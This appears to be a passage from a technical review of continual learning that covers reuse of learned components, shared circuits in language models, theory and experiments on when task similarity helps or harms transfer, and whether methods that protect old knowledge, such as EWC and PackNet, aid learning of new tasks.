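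In longer sequences of tasks, old policies can help a robot explore a new task. Wołczyk and colleagues let the robot try each of its earlier policies on a new task and use the best one for its first moves. Over a sequence of ten different tasks, this raised the forward transfer of EWC, which protects important weights, from 0.03 to 0.25. It made no clear difference to PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task. All these results come from one learning algorithm and one family of simulated tasks. In the experiments on pairs of tasks, transfer depended more on the second task than on the first.

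### Putting old parts together in a new order

A network that has learned several procedures separately might solve a new task by recombining them. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built a system to test this on six simple tasks from neuroscience. In each trial, the network waits, receives a stimulus from some direction, and must respond towards it or away from it. In the Delay tasks, the stimulus stays on during the response. In the Memory tasks, it disappears first, so the network must remember the direction. In the decision-making tasks, the network compares two stimuli and responds towards the stronger or the weaker.

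The tasks share phases such as waiting and receiving a stimulus. The "what" system estimates which phase the trial is in, and the "how" system is a recurrent network, one that updates its internal state at every moment. The "how" system has a separate small set of weights for each phase and mixes them according to the estimate:

$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, U_z V_z^{\top}$$

Here $p_t(z)$ is the estimated probability at time $t$ that the trial is in phase $z$, and $U_z V_z^{\top}$ is that phase's contribution to the recurrent weights. When a familiar phase appears in a new task, the network automatically reuses the weights it learned for that phase.

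To test recombination, Shan and colleagues first trained the system on three tasks: responding towards a remembered stimulus without a waiting period after it disappeared, responding towards it after a waiting period, and responding away from it without one. The new task, responding away from a remembered stimulus after a waiting period, combined familiar phases in a new sequence. They froze the recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn. The whole system reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three comparison methods, which had the same earlier training and could change all their weights, reached between 53% and 64% after 512 trials.

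This is strong evidence of reuse, because the frozen network could not learn a new way of responding. However, Shan and colleagues designed the system to keep the phases apart and supplied the identity of the current task. The experiment shows that recombination can work very well, but not that ordinary networks do it on their own.

In separate experiments on pairs of tasks, learning one task nearly always made the second faster to learn. The exception was a Memory task learned after a Delay or decision-making task. Its error fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly higher than when the system learned the task from scratch. Shan and colleagues point out that these pairs share fewer phases. Another possible cause is that the "what" system can't distinguish waiting before the stimulus from waiting after it, because the inputs and required responses look the same. It therefore uses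 the same weights for both. A Delay task trains those weights when there is nothing to remember, which may prepare them poorly for holding a direction in memory.

*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for recombination in a more realistic setting. A world model predicts the result of each of a robot's actions, so the robot can plan or practise without moving. The benchmark has six series of simulated tasks, each ending in a task that combines the earlier ones. For example, the robot learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside.

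Zhou and colleagues' modular world model adds three small networks, called experts, for each new task and freezes the old ones. A router sets each expert's weight. After the final task, the researchers switched off either the old experts or the new ones. In a series of tasks that involved moving cubes between coloured bins, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the complete model. In the drawer and reaching series, the old experts kept much of the complete model's performance, although their predictions became less accurate. The new experts alone did badly, and so did all the experts together when they were weighted equally.

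The model clearly used the old experts. It is less clear that the new ones were inadequate by themselves, because they had been trained only alongside the old experts and were outnumbered by two or three to one. Training a model with only new experts from the start would be a fairer test of what they could do.

The router's weights were a poor guide to reuse. They roughly matched the tasks' shared structure in three of the six series. They didn't in the drawer series, but the ablation showed that the network still relied heavily on the old experts there. The router gives each expert a fixed weight for a whole task, which may not suit tasks with successive stages, since opening a drawer and placing a cube require different experts at different times.

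Reuse also didn't make the modular model learn faster than a comparable model without experts. The modular model scored 36.2 for forward transfer on the final tasks and the model without experts scored 38.1, though the modular model forgot far less. Both models used the same visual component, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on demonstrations of every task in the benchmark, including the final ones. Without this unrealistic help, the modular model did no better than the model without experts on forward transfer or forgetting.

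### Shared circuits in language models

Language models do thousands of tasks with the same weights, so one would expect tasks to share components. Most studies examine a finished model that learned these tasks mixed together during pretraining. Such studies can therefore show that tasks share components, but not that learning one task made another easier.

Researchers usually look for circuits in attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the heads that matter most for translation. Switching off these heads lowered translation quality about twice as much as switching off random heads in the same layers. Switching them off also made the models worse at judging whether sentences are acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions in a single language.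 The paper calls this preliminary evidence that the same computations serve several tasks.

Some components may be necessary for almost every task, so the fact that two tasks share them doesn't mean that learning one helps with the other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, from five models. For most tasks, switching off the task's own circuit did more damage than switching off a random set of components of the same size and kind. But switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points using one method of finding circuits and 5.4 using another. The circuits shared most of their components, whether or not the tasks were related. In the model that Li and Subramani examined closely,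 the shared components were mainly MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani also looked for circuits made of individual neurons. These were much more specific to their tasks, but varied greatly from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. The results also depended heavily on the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one of the methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. A claim of shared circuits is therefore hard to trust if it relies on a single method.

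A component can also do different work in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same three facts about arrows between points A, B and C under two instructions. One asked whether there was a path from A to C through B, and the other whether an arrow led directly from A to C. In a small Falcon model, a small change to an early head's output affected a particular later head more than twice as strongly under the second instruction as under the first. In Gemma and Qwen models, they altered early internal signals so that the model read a different fact from the one the instruction asked for. The same heads then responded to different facts, although neither the weights nor the written prompt had changed.

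*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports something similar. On average, 73% of the heads it associates with a task were the same for two styles of prompt. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and a head that served several tasks might produce a different output for each. This is compatible with the large overlap that Li and Subramani found, since much of that overlap came from MLP blocks.

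*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests reuse more directly by applying frozen weights from Gemma 4 31B, a language model, to tasks that don't involve language. One attention head copies words when the model reads English. Removing that head did the most damage to sequence copying, and it was also the most important head for binary addition. However, the important heads could change when the researchers retrained the set-up. In one test, a retrained version could still do a recall task after they switched off the heads that had seemed critical.

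Fine-tuning studies are the closest to lifelong learning, since they compare a model before and after it trains on a task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studies how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit and added components that copied what it already did, but produced no new mechanism, even with longer training. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), by contrast, finds new circuits after fine-tuning, and finds that the connections between components change more than the components themselves. It also finds that combining the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division approximates the circuit for mixed problems well.

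These results make it plausible that language models learn new skills largely by reusing old circuits. A direct test would disable an old circuit in one copy of a model before fine-tuning, disable an equally large set of other components in a second copy, and compare how quickly the two copies learn the new task.

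## When does similarity between tasks help, and when does it harm?

Earlier learning often helps more the closer the new task is to the old one. But it can harm when two tasks look alike and need different answers, because a learner that misses the difference will keep giving the old answers. In very simple learners, it is possible to calculate where earlier learning stops helping and starts to harm.

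### A linear example

Suppose a learner predicts by multiplying each of $d$ input numbers by a weight and adding up the results. The right weights form the vector $w_1$ for the old task and $w_2$ for the new one. Both vectors have length 1. Let $r$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Identical tasks have $r = 1$, unrelated tasks have $r = 0$, and a new task that flips the sign of every old answer has $r = -1$. The inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions, so the average squared error of any weights $w$ on the new task is the squared distance from $w$ to $w_2$.

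If the learner starts the new task with its old solution, its error is

$$\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert^2 = 2(1-r)$$

A learner that starts with all its weights at zero initially predicts 0 for every input, which gives an error of 1. The old solution is a better starting point only if $r$ exceeds 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). Its error is 0.4 when $r = 0.8$ but 1.6 when $r = 0.2$. Starting from the solution to a slightly related task can therefore be worse than starting from zero, because the old solution makes large predictions that are mostly wrong.

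Suppose both learners now train on $n$ examples without noise, where $n$ is at most $d$. Each example corrects the weights in one direction and leaves the other directions unchanged. On average, a fraction $1 - n/d$ of each learner's error remains. With $r = 0.2$ and 100 dimensions, 50 examples reduce the errors to 0.8 and 0.5. The harm lasts until $n$ reaches 100, when both errors are zero.

More data reduces the harm here and never turns help into harm the way it did with Wang and colleagues' Amazon pictures. The linear learner discards its old solution wherever the new data contradict it, which not every method does.

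The learner could also start from a shrunken copy of the old solution, $c\,w_1$. Its error is then $1 - 2cr + c^2$, which is lowest at $c = r$, where it equals $1 - r^2$. With $r = 0.2$ this is 0.96, a tiny gain instead of a large loss. But the learner has to know $r$ before it has learned the new task, and estimating $r$ from data is a separate problem.

The angle also matters when a model's weights stay fixed and the earlier tasks are part of its prompt. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) finds that earlier tasks reduce the error on the current task when the angle between the tasks' weight vectors is small, and increase it when the angle is large.

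### Same features, different answers

$r$ isn't known for real tasks, so theorists often build tasks for which it is. In the teacher-student method, one network with fixed weights, the teacher, provides the right answers for random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. A second teacher provides the second task. The researcher controls exactly how similar the tasks are by choosing the teachers' weights.

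Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, used this method to separate two kinds of similarity. Tasks have similar features if they depend on the same properties of the input, and similar readouts if they turn those properties into answers in the same way. For example, a network that learns to tell odd digits from even ones, and then digits up to 4 from digits above 4, can use the same features for both tasks but needs a different readout for each. A network that learns to count blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout.

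The digit example happens to match the linear one. Suppose the network has a single output, where +1 first means "odd" and later means "above 4", and −1 means the opposite. The old answers are still right for 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and wrong for 1, 3, 6 and 8, so their correlation with the new answers is 0.2. The old network's average squared error on the new task is 1.6, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0, so it has no head start by that measure. It does have a head start in accuracy, because it classifies 60% of the digits correctly, which is better than guessing.

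In Lee and colleagues' first experiments, a student with two hidden neurons learned from two teachers with one neuron each, and received a new readout for the second task. Right after the switch, students learned faster if the teachers had similar features. Later, every student's error stopped falling at a middling level, and only students whose teachers had almost unrelated features went on to learn the second task well. Lee and colleagues note that a student starting from random weights would have had no trouble, so this is negative transfer that appears only late in training. Their measure of transfer, the fall in error on the second task since the switch, can't show it because it doesn't compare the student with one trained from scratch.

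Lee and colleagues then varied both feature similarity and readout similarity in much wider networks. The initial speed of learning depended roughly on the sum of the two. Excluding identical tasks, long-run transfer was slightly better with low feature similarity and moderate readout similarity. Readout similarity mattered even when the features were identical and the student had a new readout. They suspect that the first readout influences which features the student learns, so the features retain some information about the old answers.

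Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula for a simpler student, which is linear and has no separate readout for each task. In his model, a few hidden quantities determine both the input and the right answer. The feature similarity $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the two tasks in how these quantities produce the input, and the readout similarity $\rho_b$ is the correlation in how they produce the answer. Transfer is the reduction in error on the second task from having learned the first, before any training on the second:

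$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a)$$

| | Readout similarity 0 | Readout similarity 0.5 | Readout similarity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature similarity 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Feature similarity 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With identical features, transfer is $2\rho_b - 1$, so the threshold is again 0.5. With other values, the formula matches the linear learner that starts from a shrunken copy of its old solution, where $\rho_a$ sets how much the copy is shrunk. Unfamiliar inputs hardly activate the old weights, so the student's output stays close to zero and does little damage. Familiar inputs activate them fully and produce the old answer, whether or not it is still right. Similar features with conflicting readouts are therefore the harmful combination. The rule "round means even" did its damage in the same way, since a 3 looks round enough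 to trigger it.

Transfer is negative whenever the readout similarity is less than half the feature similarity, even if both are positive. For a given readout similarity, transfer is highest when the feature similarity equals it. Increasing the feature similarity beyond that point reduces transfer.

Switching off a random subset of the input neurons for each task can deliberately shrink the old solution. If a fraction $\alpha$ stays on, the feature similarity in the formula falls from $\rho_a$ to $\alpha\rho_a$. This helps tasks whose readouts conflict and hurts tasks whose readouts agree. If every combination of similarities between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best fraction is three quarters, but average transfer rises only from about 0.17 to 0.19. Hiratani did better by first testing the old selection of neurons on the new task. The lower the error, the more likely the student was to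 keep that selection.

Hiratani also tested the theory on handwritten digits, using an ordinary network with one hidden layer. He rearranged some of the pixels to make the features less similar, and changed the network's target outputs for each digit to make the readouts less similar. Transfer was negative when the pixels stayed in place and the outputs changed completely, and about zero when the pixels were completely rearranged and the outputs stayed the same. Many studies of lifelong learning use permuted MNIST, which creates new tasks only by rearranging pixels. Hiratani notes that this change is relatively harmless, so a method that does well on permuted MNIST may never have been tested on the harmful kind.

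### People and networks learning the same rules

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave the same pair of tasks to 305 people and to neural networks. The participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. In task A, a fixed rule connected each plant's two positions. For example, the winter position might always be 120 degrees clockwise from the summer position. The participants always gave the summer position first and saw the right answer before giving the winter position, so anyone who knew the rule could work out the winter position.

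After 120 trials of task A, participants began task B, another 120 trials with six new plants, without being told that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for the Same group, shifted by 30 degrees for the Near group, and shifted by 180 degrees for the Far group. Participants then returned to the plants from task A, with no further feedback on winter positions. Each participant was paired with a small linear network with one hidden layer, which trained on the same plants in the same order.

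People and networks both switched to task B more easily when its rule was similar to task A's. Holton and colleagues scored accuracy from 0, for the opposite side of the ring, to 1, for the exact position. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. Among people, transfer was higher in the Same group than in the Far group by 0.19 to 0.29 (95% confidence interval), and higher in the Near group than in the Far group by 0.13 to 0.23. Among networks, transfer was 0.94 higher in the Same group than in the Far group, and about 0.80 higher in the Near group than in the Far group.

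Every learner did task A before task B, so there was no baseline for learning B from scratch. But guessing positions at random would average 0.5. The Far networks must have started close to 0, much worse than guessing, because they applied the old rule and landed on the wrong side of the ring. People in the Far group made errors in all directions, so the old rule seems to have misled them less consistently.

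These results fit the linear example closely. On a ring of radius 1, the squared distance between two points is $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The old rule therefore has a squared error of 0.27 in the Near task and 4 in the Far task, compared with 1 for an answer at the centre of the ring. By this measure, the old rule would stop giving a head start at a shift of 60 degrees. Holton and colleagues tested no shift between 30 and 180 degrees, so we can't tell from their experiment where the turning point is.

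When the learners returned to task A, the Near networks applied rule B to the old plants, while the Far networks went back to rule A. People showed the same tendency more weakly. Their estimated probability of using rule B was 0.08 to 0.31 higher in the Near group than in the Far group. The networks behaved differently because the Near networks represented both sets of plants with the same features, at an angle of 0 degrees, so adjusting the features for the new rule also changed the old one. The Far networks developed a second set of features at 90 degrees to the first, which took longer to learn but left the old rule intact.

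People in the Near group differed in a way the averages don't show. Of the 80 who had learned task B, 38 kept using rule B when they returned to task A, and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. They reproduced much of the difference by changing the size of the networks' initial weights. Small initial weights lead to "rich" learning, where the network builds a few features that fit the structure of the task, while large ones lead to "lazy" learning, where it mostly uses the random features it started with.

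| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The rich networks' loss of 0.17 matches the loss from applying the old rule to plants that had moved by 30 degrees. Lumpers transferred more and generalised better within task A, but they were worse at remembering individual summer positions, which could not be worked out from a rule. They were also worse at remembering which half of the experiment each plant had appeared in (75.5% correct, against 90.2% for splitters), so the splitters were not simply paying less attention.

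The comparison between people and networks has limits. Holton and colleagues sorted people by their behaviour in a single session of about 35 minutes, and it is unclear whether the lumpers would also be lumpers in another task. They had no brain recordings, and nothing in the brain obviously corresponds to the size of a network's initial weights.

### When similar tasks are mixed together

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a brain-imaging study, found that similarity made learning harder. In the study, 54 people predicted whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of water and sunlight, and for the other, on the seed's position on a map. Every trial showed both kinds of information, and the kind of seed indicated which to use. For half of the participants, the same pattern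 determined the answer in both tasks, and for the others, the patterns differed.

The group that had a shared pattern was right in 60.4% of training trials, compared with 66.6% for the other group, although the researchers had expected the pattern to help. In the later test, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and both groups did equally well on combinations they had not seen before.

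During training, magnetic recordings of brain activity showed similar responses to corresponding points in the two tasks if the tasks shared a pattern, and dissimilar responses if they didn't. By the test, the responses were dissimilar in both groups. A likely explanation is that people whose tasks shared a pattern first had to learn to keep the two kinds of information apart.

Menghi and colleagues' neural network reproduced this result only for some inputs. When the two tasks used entirely separate inputs, a shared pattern did not affect how fast the network learned. When the inputs partly overlapped, so that water in one task resembled horizontal position in the other, a shared pattern slowed learning. When both tasks used exactly the same inputs, a shared pattern made learning much faster, because the network could treat the two tasks as one.

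This experiment alternated the two tasks, so it measured interference between tasks learned together, not forward transfer in the strict sense. Holton and colleagues taught one task at a time. A follow-up, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, compared the two schedules. Performance again suffered when tasks that shared a pattern were mixed. Teaching them in separate blocks made the shared pattern an advantage, but only if people learned about water and sunlight first and positions second.

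The schedule also affects people and networks differently. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes a task where people sort trees by leaves in one garden and by branches in another. People do better when they practise one garden at a time. A standard network trained on a simplified version learned both rules when the trials were mixed, but overwrote the first rule when they came in blocks. It behaved more like the human participants after the researchers made its task signals carry over from earlier trials and strengthened the connections that keep the tasks apart. A network that matches people under one schedule may therefore not match them under another.

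### Wider networks and real data

Most of these models are small, and their designers set the similarity by hand. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, developed a theory for networks so wide that their average behaviour becomes predictable, and tested it on photographs. They also considered a learner that keeps only its old features and trains a new readout. For linear tasks with unlimited source data, their formula for the error can be written as

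$$\text{error} = (1-\nu)\left[1 - r^2\,u(2-u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\chi\nu}{1+\chi\nu}$$

Here $\nu$ is $n/d$, the number of target examples per dimension, and $\chi$ measures how strongly the source task shaped the features. The scratch baseline is $1-\nu$, as in the linear example. The term in brackets is never more than 1, so the old features can't do harm. With $\nu = 0.5$ and $\chi = 2$, the formulas give these errors:

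| Similarity $r$ | From scratch | Starting from the old solution | Old features, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.485 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.125 |

Discarding the readout loses some of the benefit when tasks agree but removes the harm when they conflict. Because $r$ appears in the formula only as $r^2$, an old task whose answers are all the opposite of the new task's is as good a source as an identical one. The new readout learns to use the same feature with the opposite sign.

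This guarantee depends on plentiful source data. With too few source examples, the features also reflect accidental patterns, and Lauditi and colleagues show that the result can be worse than starting from scratch. Extremely strong feature learning is also risky, because it leaves only one feature, the old solution. A new readout then cannot reduce the error below $1 - r^2$, however much target data is available. With $r = 0.8$ that floor is 0.36, so the old feature helps until there are 0.64 examples per dimension and hurts after that. The Amazon pictures may have become harmful for a similar reason.

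A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object from 10,000 real photographs learned to distinguish two other kinds from 200 photographs with less error than a network trained from scratch. The benefit shrank with more photographs of the new objects. Difficulty also mattered, since learning a linear function first helped with a quadratic one, but learning a fifth-degree polynomial first didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the functions in the first pair depended on the same direction in the input, while those in the second pair depended on directions with a cosine of 0.8.

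A single number for similarity may also be misleading, because it depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a student on a teacher that changed gradually, and divided the same path into more or fewer tasks while keeping the total amount of training the same. The division changed which parts of the path the student remembered. They measured only retention, but the division also changes how similar neighbouring tasks are, so it probably affects forward transfer too. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reports that even when two tasks used the same features in the same way, training on the second made those features stronger, and the old readout, which was fitted to weaker ones, misread them.

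Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, calculate similarity from the data instead of setting it by hand, using the features of the network that will learn the tasks. In networks with a shared readout, how much the tasks' relevant features overlapped minus how far their rules agreed predicted forgetting, which fits the danger that Hiratani identified. The overlap between the inputs alone did not predict it.

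They found a different kind of harm in networks with a separate readout for each task and a very strong penalty on changing the shared weights. If there are fewer training examples than hidden neurons, the new readout can fit the examples without any change to the features. With more examples, the features have to change, and the outcome depends on a similarity score $\gamma$, which is 1 for identical tasks and about 0 for unrelated ones. While there are fewer than $1/\gamma^2$ examples per neuron, the network retains the old task perfectly and fits all the new task's training examples, but fails completely on unseen examples from the new task.

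For instance, a network with 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples has 2 examples per neuron. It should generalise on a second task with a similarity of 0.84, where the threshold is 1.4 examples per neuron, but fail on one with a similarity of 0.52, where the threshold is 3.7. The predicted thresholds matched simulations on two versions of MNIST. The network fails because the penalty lets the features change only in ways that leave the old task untouched, and those changes are too small to capture the new rule, not because an old answer misleads it.

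## Does remembering old tasks better make new ones easier?

A learner that remembers more of its old tasks should have more to reuse on new ones, but retaining old tasks can also make new ones harder to learn. The heavily penalised network at the end of the last section, for example, kept its old task perfectly but failed to learn the new one. The effect depends largely on whether the mechanism that protects old knowledge also restricts the network while it learns a new task.

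### How a network protects old knowledge

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They reasoned that many different settings of a large network's weights do a task equally well, so at least one solution to the new task probably lies close to the old solution. To find it, the network minimises

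$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness $F_i$.

$F_i$ measures the weight's importance to the old task. To estimate it, the researcher runs the trained network on the old task and calculates how strongly the log-probability of an answer responds to a tiny change in the weight:

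$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ approximates how sharply the old error would rise if weight $i$ moved near the old solution. In a network that tells 0 from 1, a weight that feeds the curve detector has a high $F_i$. A weight attached to a corner pixel that is blank in every picture has an $F_i$ of zero, so it can move freely.

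Suppose a weight contributes $\frac{1}{2}(1-m)^2$ to the new task's error, where $m$ is how far the weight has moved. Training on the new task alone would move it by 1. With the penalty, it moves by $1/(1+\lambda F_i)$, which is 0.91 if $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1 but only 0.10 if $\lambda F_i$ is 9. Penalties from earlier tasks add up, so if $\lambda F_i$ is 0.5 for every task, the weight moves by 0.67 after one earlier task but by only 0.17 after ten whose penalties all pull it toward the same value.

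On permuted MNIST, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. EWC, which penalizes changes more for weights that matter more to earlier tasks, reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. It also let tasks share weights. Two tasks that differed only in a small square of rearranged pixels relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly all the pixels differed, the tasks used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output.

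Distillation protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) first runs the new task's pictures through the old network and records its responses. For example, a network trained only on 0s and 1s might give a certain 3 an 80% probability of being a 0. The network then learns the correct new labels while still reproducing the recorded responses, even the wrong ones. The method needs no old pictures, and putting more weight on the recorded responses favours the old tasks over the new one.

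Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, combined distillation with EWC so that a network could learn each new task without any penalty. Their system has two parts of fixed size. In the "progress" phase, the active column learns the new task and can use features from the knowledge base, which stays fixed, through connections at every layer. In the "compress" phase, the active column stays fixed and the knowledge base learns to give the same answers, by minimising

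$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{KB}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \gamma F_i^*\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The first term measures how far the knowledge base's outputs, $\pi^{\text{KB}}$, are from the active column's, $\pi_k$. The second is an EWC penalty on the knowledge base, where $F_i^*$ is a running total of parameter importance. After each task, the total becomes $\gamma F_i^* + F_i$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a task's contribution halves after about 14 more tasks, so the protection of old tasks fades over time.

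### What protection costs

Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on one to five Atari games and then on another game, and compared the final score on that last game with the score of a network trained on it alone. With EWC, the network reached 55% of that score after one earlier game and 54% after five. Fine-tuning reached 117% after one game but only 98% after five. The active column, restarted from random weights for every game, reached 127% and 128%. Those last two figures were measured before compression, so they don't show how much of the new skill the knowledge base would keep.

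Schwarz and colleagues think that accumulated penalties restrict the network too much. But EWC did about as badly after one game as after five, so a single penalty was apparently enough to restrict it. The games also have little in common. On a series of similar mazes, a version of EWC with a running total showed positive transfer, although less than fine-tuning did.

The *Continual World* benchmark gives more detailed evidence. Wołczyk and colleagues chose ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The robot goes through the whole series twice. To see how much transfer was possible, they first fine-tuned robots on every ordered pair of tasks. Few pairs showed harm, and it was small. They then took the most helpful earlier task for each task in the sequence and averaged the results:

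$$\text{RT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\max_{j<i}\text{FT}(j,i)$$

$\text{FT}(j,i)$ is the forward transfer from task $j$ to task $i$, measured by the area between the learning curves, and $N$ is 20. The result, 0.46, is the value expected from a robot that remembered everything useful. This target is probably a little too high because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates.

One study compared several ways of protecting old tasks. Memory-aware synapses (MAS) resembles elastic weight consolidation (EWC) but rates a weight's importance by its effect on the network's outputs. PackNet prunes the weights a task can do without, freezes the rest and reuses the pruned weights for later tasks.

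| Method | Forgetting | Success right after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.78 | +0.20 |
| PackNet | 0.00 | 0.80 | +0.19 |
| EWC | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| MAS | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Keeping all old data | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

(The third column is the final success rate plus forgetting.)

All three penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but they made the robot learn more slowly than it would have from scratch. PackNet forgot nothing and transferred about as well as fine-tuning, so preventing forgetting doesn't have to reduce transfer. However, using PackNet requires knowing the number of tasks in advance and which task the robot is facing.

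No method came close to 0.46. Transfer even fell when the tasks were repeated, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Loss of plasticity could be one reason.

Some choices in the set-up may make memory look less useful than it could be. Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each method for average success across all tasks at the end of the sequence, which rewards retention more than fast learning. Where possible, they also protected only the actor and let the critic adapt freely because this worked better, although the critic helped most in their later transplant experiments. The method that kept all old data couldn't exempt the critic from protection, and old data had also done great harm in those experiments.

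Forgetting can also reduce transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues took a task A that helped a robot learn a task C and put a less helpful task B between them. The robot then learned C less well than when it went straight from A to C. This suggests that better memory of A would help, but the methods that protected A often did no better on C than fine-tuning, and even PackNet had limited success.

### Testing the features without the penalty

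A penalty may slow a network's learning even if its old features would be very useful for the new task. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, therefore measured the features separately. Before each new task, they froze the network's features and trained a probe on a few labelled examples per class. The penalty doesn't affect the probe, and the network's training then continues as usual.

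One study compared fine-tuning, replay and three other methods. AGEM adjusts each training step so that the error on stored examples doesn't rise. Multitask training uses all the old data alongside the new. FOMAML also uses all the old data, and trains the network so that a few training steps on some examples of a task improve its answers on other examples of the same task.

They then calculated the rank correlation between retention and probe accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that networks that forgot less always had more accurate probes, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The table gives the range of correlations for probes with 5, 10 and 20 examples per class.

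| Benchmark | Sequence | From random weights | From an ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 Superclasses | 5 tasks of 20 classes | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 10 classes, photographs from 10 successive years | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
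| CLEAR100 | 100 classes, photographs from 10 successive years | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Split ImageNet | 100 tasks of 10 classes | 0.79 to 0.85 | Not tested |

Every correlation is positive, though those for CIFAR-100 Superclasses with five examples are not statistically significant. The correlations pool repeated runs of only five or six methods, so there are fewer independent data points than runs.

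It is also hard to tell whether remembering caused the better features. Multitask training and FOMAML tended to forget least and have the best features, but they had all the old data to train on. Seeing more varied pictures at once might both improve the features and reduce forgetting.

EWC allows a cleaner comparison because it stores no pictures. On Split CIFAR-10, average forgetting was 32 percentage points with fine-tuning, 26 with a uniform penalty and 22 with EWC. Probes with ten examples per class scored 71.6%, 72.7% and 74.3%, respectively. Scores rose as forgetting fell, as Chen and colleagues would predict, but each score is uncertain by about two points.

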